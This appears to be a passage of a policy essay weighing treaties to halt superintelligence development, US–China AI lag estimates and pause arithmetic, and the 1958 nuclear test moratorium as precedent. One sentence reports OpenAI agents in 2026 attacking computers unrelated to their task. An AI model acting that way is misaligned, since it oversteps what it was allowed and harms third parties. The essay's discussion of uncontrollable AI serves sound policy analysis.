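In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares speak directly to people in government. They "guess" that before there is a treaty, countries or national leaders begin "signaling openness to that treaty". They write that major powers should send the message that they would rather not die of machine superintelligence, and would prefer a treaty and a coalition around not building it. They add that the goal is not for a country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall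 behind".

The word "guess" makes this a hedged prediction about how treaties start, which is weaker than a claim that talks cannot start any other way.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples from October 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, acknowledged that superintelligence carries risks, and Xi Jinping published a document that included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". They describe Xi's words as weak signals. In their account, neither man said that his country would accept a halt. The same is true of the officials' remarks they collect online under *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, including one politician's warning about AI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god". Such remarks show that a politician has heard the warnings, but a rival government learns almost nothing from them about what that politician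 would sign.

A government could easily send even the message that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend without meaning it, so the message would probably help only if most governments already prefer mutual restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any leader who understands the danger to prefer it, so for them the hard part is getting leaders to understand the danger.

Mowshowitz thinks the book is probably right about the danger but does not endorse an immediate ban. He wants governments to work now on being able to agree on and enforce a treaty, in case they need one later. He also thinks that China has shown many signs of being open to coordination and that the United States is the bigger obstacle.

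### Why they don't want the leading country to stop first

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They base these estimates on how far apart the countries' models were in 2025, and note that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

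MIRI's team calls a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and keep going. Halting alone might even do harm, because only the more cautious countries would stop, so whoever reached superintelligence would be more likely to be reckless.

ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, applies similar reasoning to American data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, it rejects a US ban on building new data centres as "unilateral disarmament" and asks for conditional agreements, so that no country has to restrict itself alone. Yet in Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home as well as seek an international agreement.

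These two positions are compatible as long as the domestic law covers only superintelligence itself. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a law against it would cost American companies little today and therefore would not impress Beijing much. If Congress also banned the training and research that lead to it, the law would be a costly signal, but the United States would then be stopping alone, which ControlAI wants to avoid.

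### How the MIRI agreement might begin

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. In an appendix, they describe how the United States and China might reach it in stages, but they call this account a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

The plan begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state. They would renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both countries would also start tracking their own chips and researching verification methods. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after this, while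 jointly testing ways to check what chips are doing. The agreement would then take effect. During the halt, the world would work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and would build it only after solving them.

In this scenario, the heads of state speak first, but about cyberattacks. Neither has to say at the outset that he would accept a halt, and each could become more willing during the talks about risks. That fits the weak form of the precondition claim and counts somewhat against the strong form. However, the scenario is only an illustration, and the UN's talks on cyber conflict have not yet produced binding limits.

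Yudkowsky and Soares published their own draft treaty online, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In a footnote, they advise against taking smaller steps first. They think the situation is already out of hand and might not become clearer before it is too late. Under their draft, countries would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities.

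The two drafts also differ on who would govern. The online version has a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and most decisions need only a majority. An American president or Chinese leader who signed it could lose a vote on how much AI his own country may train. Under the November version's two-member council, neither leader could be outvoted, though the council could deadlock. This arrangement probably makes it easier for either leader to say in advance that he would join.

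Scher and colleagues also say that governments could immediately set up hotlines, develop tamper-resistant chips, share the locations of large data centres with other countries that have substantial AI capabilities, and refrain from building covert data centres. They don't rank these steps, but sharing locations and giving up covert sites seem the most useful as signals because, like inspections, they would hinder a cheating government most.

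### Countries that stay outside

Even if the United States and China both signed, a third country might build superintelligence. MIRI's team describes several ways that countries outside the agreement could weaken it without building superintelligence. Companies could move banned research there. A few emigrating researchers could make a large difference, because so few people can do the work. Foreign firms free of safety rules could undercut firms in member countries, which would then lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement. Members would also have to pay for watching every country that hasn't joined, and this burden would be heaviest at the beginning, when there are many countries to watch and few to share the cost.

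MIRI proposes rewarding countries that join and penalizing those that don't. Members would get supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters, and richer countries would help poorer ones with the cost of joining. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from non-parties and stop those countries from buying AI chips or the equipment for making them. It would have a lot of power over the chip supply because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of them, largely in a couple of plants, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. A non-party's existing supply would also shrink as its chips wore out.

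Member countries would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

The chip controls would have to work much better than today's. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A thousand of those chips, running at full capacity, would pass the 10^24 limit in about 12 days. China would be a member, which would close the largest known leak, and a run of that size would not by itself produce superintelligence. But a small leak elsewhere could be enough to break the limit, and researchers in a non-party could keep improving what those chips can do. MIRI's team thinks a rogue state with little computing power would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage in this way.

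Scher and colleagues point to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that pursue a forbidden technology. North Korea is a worrying example because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered severe sanctions and built the bomb anyway. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions were not enough. Other countries have been able to live with one more nuclear power, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, they could not survive a single failure to stop a country from building it.

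The withdrawal clause is meant to prevent a repeat. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording comes from earlier treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice. During the notice period, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. After leaving, it would still face sanctions, sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

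A state that left in order to race would have strong reasons not to hand anything over. A commenter on *New Report*, a LessWrong discussion of the agreement, raises the possibility that nations or companies could pull out suddenly and disastrously during a 30-year halt. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that governments could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or they could put key infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it. Making it harder to leave would make a signature stronger evidence of a government's intentions, but it would also make it harder for a leader to say early on that she would sign.

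### Signing now and stopping later

A leader who is not yet frightened enough to halt AI might still agree to halt it later. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on this. Its members would commit now but stop only when AI reached an agreed level of danger. Unlike the conditional commitments described earlier, this one depends on the state of the technology. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* argues that the world can't count on alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values, to make such a treaty unnecessary. Alignment research has progressed much more slowly than AI itself, and people disagree about which values to use. Even if alignment worked, one friendly AI would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one.

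The worked example shows why the idea is attractive. A president who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent will not stop, however much she trusts her rival. But she might sign a treaty that takes effect only when she and others judge the chance to be 20 percent, since she would then need to be only about 52 percent sure that her rival would stop too. She gives up little by signing today, so her signature is easy to get, but her rival also learns little from it about whether she will stop when the time comes.

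Scher and colleagues object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. If the members notice them too late, a dangerous model will already exist, and they will have to control how people use it as well as what companies train, which requires far more intrusive inspection. Meanwhile, chips will spread to more places, and governments may start building secret facilities. The members could reduce these risks by setting the danger level low and counting chips from the start. The conditional treaty would then look a lot like the early stages of MIRI's scenario.

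PauseAI would start with a summit. It thinks the United States, and California in particular, should pause, because virtually all the leading companies are there. But it doesn't expect any country to pause for long without the others, so it wants leaders to meet with a treaty as their main goal. Stating that goal in advance matters. A president reveals little by attending a general conference on AI, such as the one Britain hosted in 2023, but if she agrees to attend a meeting announced as an effort to reach a treaty to pause AI, she signals some openness to one before she arrives.

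### Could middle powers go first?

Most proposals so far rely on the United States and China to act first. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* instead suggests that France, Britain, the European Union or any other willing states begin by forming a coalition open to every country. They would also announce in advance, in deliberately ambiguous terms, which developments in AI they would act to deter. This is meant to persuade reluctant countries that a race is self-defeating. If these states wait, they remain exposed to a race they do not control while the leading countries gain advantages that are hard to reverse.

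Like Norway and Finland, most such states have little frontier AI to give up, but they would take other risks. MIRI's team notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, and counts on this dependence to draw them into a treaty led by the two powers. A hostile American government could use the same dependence to punish them for starting a treaty without it. They might also lose researchers to countries with no restrictions, and the early costs of monitoring would fall most heavily on the smallest members.

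Using threats to deter other countries' AI projects is even riskier. If a European government announced a threshold and an American company crossed it, the government would have to back down or confront a nuclear-armed ally it relies on for defence.

Rufo Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, thinks this whole approach is irrelevant because even a perfect treaty with 100 signatories would not matter unless the United States and China signed too. He doubts that Xi would join a treaty led by others, and he is sure that Trump would not. Since Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, Guerreschi concludes that the critical question is whether anyone can persuade Trump to lead a treaty with Xi.

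Most countries probably have little influence over whether the superpowers agree to a treaty. A few have much more, because they control parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and two of the three main makers of the memory that AI chips need are South Korean. If these three countries made further exports depend on progress towards a treaty, neither the United States nor China could ignore them. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security, so they have the most to lose by trying it.

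### Is a treaty the wrong tool?

Some critics accept that superintelligence could kill everyone but think a treaty is far too weak a response. They argue that governments break treaties, and that only something like a world government could ensure that nobody ever builds it. Scher and colleagues rely more on inspections and tracked chips than on promises, but admit that it is hard to predict how well these measures would work. They imagine leaders having to choose between the risks of a secret project somewhere and those of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

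On their website, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a treaty need not last forever. They say the world has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well for eighty years, and that a delay that long might well be enough. This seems reasonable, since a treaty that will probably fail eventually is still worth a lot to someone who expects to die within a few years without it.

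The Free Beacon objects that treaties like the nuclear one depend on guarantees that Washington cannot give for AI. It argues that cyberattacks are already so common that no sane leader would give up advanced AI tools for cybersecurity and hope that somebody else would punish the attackers. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by letting countries keep using existing models to find and fix weaknesses in their software. But they would not get better models, which would put them at a disadvantage if hackers in a country outside the treaty did.

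An article in Lawfare that argues against AI safety treaties says the gains from AI are likely to be uneven. The United States is the clear leader and will probably benefit most, while the European Union worries about its "digital sovereignty" and Emmanuel Macron wants more AI development in Europe. These differences would make it hard to win support for MIRI's agreement in either place. Americans would give up the most, and Europeans, who already resent depending on American technology, would at first have no seat on the council that decides what they may build. Scher and colleagues say the council could expand to include other states with significant power or leverage over AI.

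### Leaders who don't believe the danger is that great

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty about extinction, and many politicians are surely more doubtful than he is. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They also point out that governments impose strict safety rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely.

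But nuclear regulators do not have to worry that a rival will gain a decisive advantage while they inspect a reactor. In the worked example, a president who put the danger at 10 percent still had to be 82 percent sure that her rival would cooperate. She could be less sure if she thought extinction was worse than the example's payoffs assumed. So a 10 percent risk may well justify wanting a treaty without giving a president enough reason to trust one.

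Scher and colleagues also argue that leaders could support a halt for other reasons, because it would slow mass unemployment, make powerful AI harder to misuse and reduce the risk of war between countries racing to build it. This could broaden support, but a leader who cares mainly about these problems might prefer a narrower agreement that addresses them directly and lets AI development continue.

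Yudkowsky and Soares don't think every leader has to be convinced. They argue that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed their survival depended on stopping superintelligence, and clearly said they would defend themselves against anyone who tried to build it, then even a leader who thought they were wrong probably wouldn't defy them.

### Enforcement by force

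MIRI's draft treaty explicitly allows a member to sabotage an AI project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres if sanctions and other measures fail, or if there is no time for them. The member could do this whether or not the target country had joined the treaty. It would have to limit the harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression.

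Countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that the allies must destroy a country's data centre even if it threatens to respond with nuclear weapons, because data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons can. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* made a similar argument, and a critic in an online discussion of it objected that attacking countries which never signed a treaty does not enforce that treaty. The legal point is sound, since states are generally bound only by treaties they accept. MIRI's draft appeals instead to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and few lawyers would describe a training run as an armed attack.

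Scher and colleagues answer that being explicit makes war less likely, because a government that knows its data centre will be attacked is less likely to build it. They also note that countries have used force to stop dangerous weapons programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if the target could.

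Force would be hardest to use against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If inspectors caught either one cheating, attacking it could start a nuclear war, and a council that needs both countries' consent could hardly rule against either. The other country could still threaten to resume the race, but that threat only works if inspectors discover the cheating early enough for that country to catch up.

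## What the United States would lose by stopping alone

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

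This fear combines two beliefs: a prediction that China would soon overtake a country that stopped, and a judgement that coming second would be a disaster. Researchers have at least some evidence they can use to check the prediction.

### How far behind China is

When analysts say that China is seven months behind, they usually mean that its best model does about as well on some set of tests as the best American model did seven months ago. The gap depends heavily on which tests are used. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results showing its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), ran the same model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that it was about eight months behind. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing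 with China, but its figure is probably the better one because it committed to its tests in advance and two of them were not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on another test, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking skills. Both are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old American models on short tasks, but only an almost seven-month-old model in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the simulation, falling short of a seven-month-old model that had not been the best even when it was new. UK AISI tested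 only hacking skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This second figure doesn't measure China's lag, though people sometimes quote it that way, because it includes open models from every country, leaves out closed Chinese models, and covers a much shorter period.

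When Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some commentators concluded that Chinese models had caught up with American ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the top American models at front-end coding, the work of building what a website's visitors see. A week later, the British and American governments' testers published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack, while the best American models got past step 28. In 41 tasks attacking the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

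In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to everyday office tasks and short coding problems, and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. The choice of index alone changed the estimate by a factor of three or four.

Newer estimates also differ. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, 3 percent below the best American model's 83.4. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Nobody can convert that difference into months without knowing how hard the remaining questions are. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat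 as models may fall behind*, thought that the gap might reach nine months. Four to nine months seems a reasonable range for general ability, with a smaller gap in some kinds of coding.

All the figures in months measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have since matched. If the United States stopped, the important figure would be how long China took to catch up, which scaling01 also estimated. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and scaling01's central estimates are that Chinese models would match it 8.6 to 11 months later. That is longer than Kimi K3's backward-looking lag because Anthropic had been improving its models faster than any Chinese company, so a Chinese company would need more time to make the same progress.

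The American lead in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, while the Korea Times figures cited earlier imply five times as much. Part of the gap between these estimates may come from how each source counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On either estimate, Chinese companies do surprisingly well with the computing power they have.

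### How long the lead would last

Let L be the lead in months and m the length of an American pause. Let f be China's speed during the pause as a fraction of its former speed. China covers f × m months of ground while the United States stands still, so a lead of L − f × m remains. With a lead of seven months and a pause of six, that leaves one month if China keeps its former speed (f = 1) and four months if its speed halves (f = 0.5). These numbers are only an illustration, as are the others in this table, which shows the lead left after pauses of different lengths:

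| Length of pause | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| 6 months | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 12 months | −5 | 1 | 4 |
| 24 months | −17 | −5 | 1 |

A negative number means that China is ahead. The large negative numbers are probably exaggerated, since China would have nobody to follow once it was ahead.

The lead lasts L/f months, which is 7, 14 or 28 months in the three columns. The United States can therefore still be ahead after a short pause, but in an open-ended one it will eventually lose its lead unless China stops too. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

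A president could try to avoid that by promising to resume once the lead had shrunk to two months. Starting from a seven-month lead, this would allow a pause of five months if China kept its speed and ten if its speed halved. But she would need to know how far behind China was, and estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed ranged from under two months to over five. Kimi K3 was also a released model. If a Chinese company kept its best model secret, she might resume too late.

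Slowing down is less risky than stopping. If the United States runs at a fraction g of its former speed and China at a fraction f of its own, a lead of L months becomes L − (f − g) × m after m months. After a year at half speed, a seven-month lead shrinks to one month if China keeps its former speed, but stays at seven months if China also slows by half.

### What sets China's speed

#### Chips

Qian thinks that the main limit on Chinese AI is the supply of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power does not help a company that lacks the chips to use it. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and Ahmed reports that by November 2026 Chinese companies also faced tighter rules on renting them.

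An American halt would not by itself loosen these controls, but chipmakers that lost orders from American AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby for permission to sell to Chinese ones. The government would have to resist that pressure for as long as the halt lasted.

Some analysts doubt that the controls achieve much. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, attributes China's gains to growing expertise and to researchers who get more out of Chinese-made hardware. But the gains alone do not show that the controls have failed, because Chinese companies might have progressed faster without them.

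Export controls might also make a treaty harder to get. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead. It likens this to the "Subversion" case of Roussel and colleagues, where only the leader pauses, and argues that the laggard would stop because it feared a catastrophe, not because it lacked chips. A president who relies on export controls to make a lone pause safe may therefore give Beijing less reason to join it.

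#### Copying

Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. They can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. This is only part of what ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies also adopt methods that American labs have already proved, buy similar training data more cheaply, and read what American researchers publish. Spies may also steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

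Nobody knows how much of this comes from distillation. Anthropic says it has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese labs. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. This could be because Chinese companies copy American models, because catching up is easier than leading, or because Chinese companies train for well-known tests.

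If the United States stopped alone, China might keep advancing at close to its normal speed until it caught up, because it could still copy the American models already on the market. It might slow down only after that, when it had no newer models to copy. Copying may therefore affect how far ahead China could get more than whether it caught up. American companies could reduce the risk by withdrawing their best models when they stopped, though they could not take back what others had already learned from them.

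#### Researchers

Qian concludes that a slowdown would not last long enough for any loss of talent to matter much. More than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to figures that Qian cites. Leading Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American labs and have fewer chips for experiments.

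That seems right for a pause of a few months. But these people stayed while American labs were racing, partly for the chance to work on the best models in the world. A halt with no end date would take that away. 80,000 Hours says that more and more of the top researchers who studied in China are already staying there to work. They might find it easier to recruit former colleagues from America if the Americans had nothing new to build.

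#### AI that does AI research

China could also speed up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, partly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If Chinese companies reached that stage during an American pause, f could rise above 1. At f = 1.5, a six-month pause would turn a seven-month lead into a two-month deficit.

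### Halting training or only halting release

The United States could let companies keep training new models but forbid them to release any. ChinaTalk thinks this would preserve the real gap between American and Chinese models and might even widen it. Suppose that following the Americans is worth about six months of progress to China. If American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. The gap between publicly released models would narrow, but the gap between the models inside the labs would not. American companies would lose revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to their Chinese competitors. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

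However, a halt to release protects people mainly from misuse by customers and does little about AI that escapes control inside a company. In the summer of 2026, a group of agents built by OpenAI attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. A release ban would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still running the agents internally.

Pausing only the release of models would also be a poor signal to Beijing. Chinese officials could see that American companies had stopped releasing models, but they would have good reason to suspect that the companies were still developing better ones. The United States would give up more by halting training, so a halt would be more convincing, provided that China could verify it.

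Governments could also limit the inputs to training, such as computing power, without stopping training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) tentatively proposes measures of this kind under American law. ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

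Suppose, for example, that every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of capability. A country with 16 times as much computing power as its rival is four doublings ahead, and if it gives up half, it is still three doublings ahead. With only five times as much, its lead would shrink from a little over two doublings to a little over one. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China. This argument supports a partial slowdown but not a complete halt, in which the United States would make no progress however many chips it had.

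### What the lead is worth

The case for protecting every month of the lead depends on how much difference a small lead can make. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which an authoritarian state could use to conquer the world. He adds that a lead makes the race safer, because two closely matched sides will abandon caution.

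In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. He raises a good question for anyone who believes both that superintelligence would be overwhelming and that its first owner would be safe.

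If the United States stopped training and China caught up with today's American models, the United States would not be defeated, because it would still have its chips and could run many more copies of its models than China could run of its own. scaling01 makes a similar point about war, where the number of copies a country can run would matter as well as their quality.

The United States would still lose time to prepare its defences. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best systems to fix weaknesses before attackers get anything as good. If Chinese companies matched the best American models during a halt and published their own, as they usually do, American defenders would have no better model than the attackers had. Kimi K3 has already completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts, though that network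 had no active defenders.

Aschenbrenner's point about safety also supports some kind of pause. A lead makes the race safer because the country in front has time to be careful, but its lead shrinks as it uses that time. A government that refuses to give up even a month of its lead gets none of this benefit. Amodei wants as large a lead as possible to provide "breathing room" for a slowdown. His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. It has a commercial interest in this position, since the resulting policies would hold back its Chinese competitors.

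Nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted the United States to extend its lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Qian attributes this to anxiety about losing, which makes people notice every sign of Chinese strength and discount the benchmarks. That explanation is partly fair, but an official who doesn't know whether the gap is two months or nine has some reason to be anxious.

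For someone who thinks that nobody could control superintelligence, the American lead matters mostly because it could allow a delay. Suppose the United States would build an uncontrollable system in 12 months if it carried on. If it stopped for good and China continued at its former speed, China would need seven months to catch up with the best American model and 12 more to build the system, or 19 in total. At half that speed, China would need 38 months. A lone halt would then delay the disaster by between 7 and 26 months. MIRI considers that too short, and the delay would save nobody unless governments used it to reach an agreement or researchers used it to find a way to control such a system. If the system turned out to be controllable, the same halt would have let China build it first.

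## The nuclear test halts of 1958 to 1963

A country that halts alone benefits most from the delay if the halt leads to an agreement. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union and the United States both tried to reach one by stopping their nuclear tests. Governments test nuclear devices to find out whether new designs work, so a test halt slows the development of better weapons but leaves existing ones in place, much as a halt to AI training would leave today's models running. Neither country tested for almost three years. They then resumed testing, and in 1963 they signed a treaty.

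### The Soviet halt of March 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed an end to all Soviet nuclear tests. (The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, an official digest of American records, gives 27 March, but the Soviet texts give the 31st.) On 4 April the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked President Dwight Eisenhower to stop testing too, and sent a similar letter to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. The Soviet Union would consider itself free to test again if the others refused, according to *End of Nuclear Tests*, a New Zealand press report in Papers Past.

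At first the Soviet Union gave up very little by halting its tests. It had just finished a test series "of unprecedented intensity", as Eisenhower pointed out in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1958), sent on 8 April, and it would have needed time to prepare the next one anyway. American laboratories spent two years preparing for each series in the Pacific. If Soviet laboratories needed even half as long, Khrushchev was promising not to hold tests that his country wasn't yet ready to hold. He could also expect to be free of the promise soon, because the United States had already scheduled tests for that summer. At *The President's News Conference* (1958) of 26 March, Eisenhower had announced plans to invite UN observers to one of them.

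Washington treated the halt as propaganda. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), the first official response was that the halt gave no assurance against cheating. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought its purpose was to damage America's reputation. Eisenhower was tempted to respond with propaganda of his own. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange of letters records him telling Dulles that one possible counter-proposal might "make Khrushchev squirm".

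But the halt changed American policy. In a secret State Department memorandum of 30 April, Dulles told Eisenhower that four outside advisers thought the slight military gains from more testing were not worth the political losses, which could leave the United States morally isolated. He recommended agreeing to a halt after the current tests. James Killian, the president's science adviser, added that further testing would help the Soviet programme more than the American one.

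People could accept these arguments without believing that Khrushchev was sincere. The halt put pressure on Washington through public opinion in countries such as Japan, India and Britain, where people feared radioactive fallout. A one-sided AI halt might create similar pressure, but only if people abroad came to fear AI as much as they feared fallout.

### From technical talks to an American offer

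Eisenhower's letter of 8 April proposed that technicians from both sides study how to police a halt, but it did not offer to stop testing. Khrushchev did not accept at first, as Eisenhower complained on 28 April. Khrushchev soon changed his mind, and experts from East and West met in Geneva from July until 21 August. They concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect tests. The estimate at the time was that 170 stations would identify explosions of 5 kilotons (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT) with 90 percent reliability, and that 650 stations would work down to 1 kiloton.

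The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from mid-August shows how much the conference had changed the debate in Washington, even without formally committing anyone to a halt. Donald Quarles of the Defense Department thought a halt would hurt the United States militarily, but also that by going to Geneva the government had implicitly committed itself to one if inspection could be agreed. John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, disagreed, but Dulles expected a severe public reaction if the experts agreed on a system and nobody used it. American willingness therefore grew partly out of the work on verification. This is a reason for engineers to start before leaders declare their willingness, although in this case one of the two leaders already had.

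In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued on 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) offered to negotiate a supervised end to testing, with talks starting on 31 October. If the other nuclear powers accepted this in principle, the United States would stop testing for a year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union tested. It could then extend the halt year by year if inspections worked and wider arms control progressed.

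The commitment had a military drawback. McCone said the warhead for the new Polaris missile had so far reached only part of its intended power, and that defensive weapons also needed tests. But the offer left ten weeks for testing before it took effect. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a warning that a nine-month halt would seem like a gap before the next series, planned for the middle of 1959. A full year would delay that series by at least a few months.

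In a statement circulated at the United Nations, the Soviet government accused the Americans and British of evading an immediate halt "on various pretexts". At the end of August Khrushchev accepted the date for talks and proposed holding them in Geneva, but he wanted the talks to produce a permanent ban in two or three weeks, according to Papers Past's *Nuclear Test Talks*. In late September the Soviet Union resumed testing after a halt of about six months.

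Both governments had therefore offered to stop at a time that suited them, and each had noticed that the other had done so. The more convincing acts came later. On 31 October the United States stopped on schedule with its test series unfinished. The Soviet Union tested again in the first days of November, after the talks had begun. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer. He said the United States would still continue its halt for the time being, whereas an insincere president could have used the Soviet tests as an excuse to finish his own.

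The Soviet Union then stopped too. Eisenhower's patience may have helped, but Soviet scientists may simply have finished the tests they wanted to do. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* describes the Soviet aim as rough parity with American and British testing for 1958.

### Almost three years without a treaty

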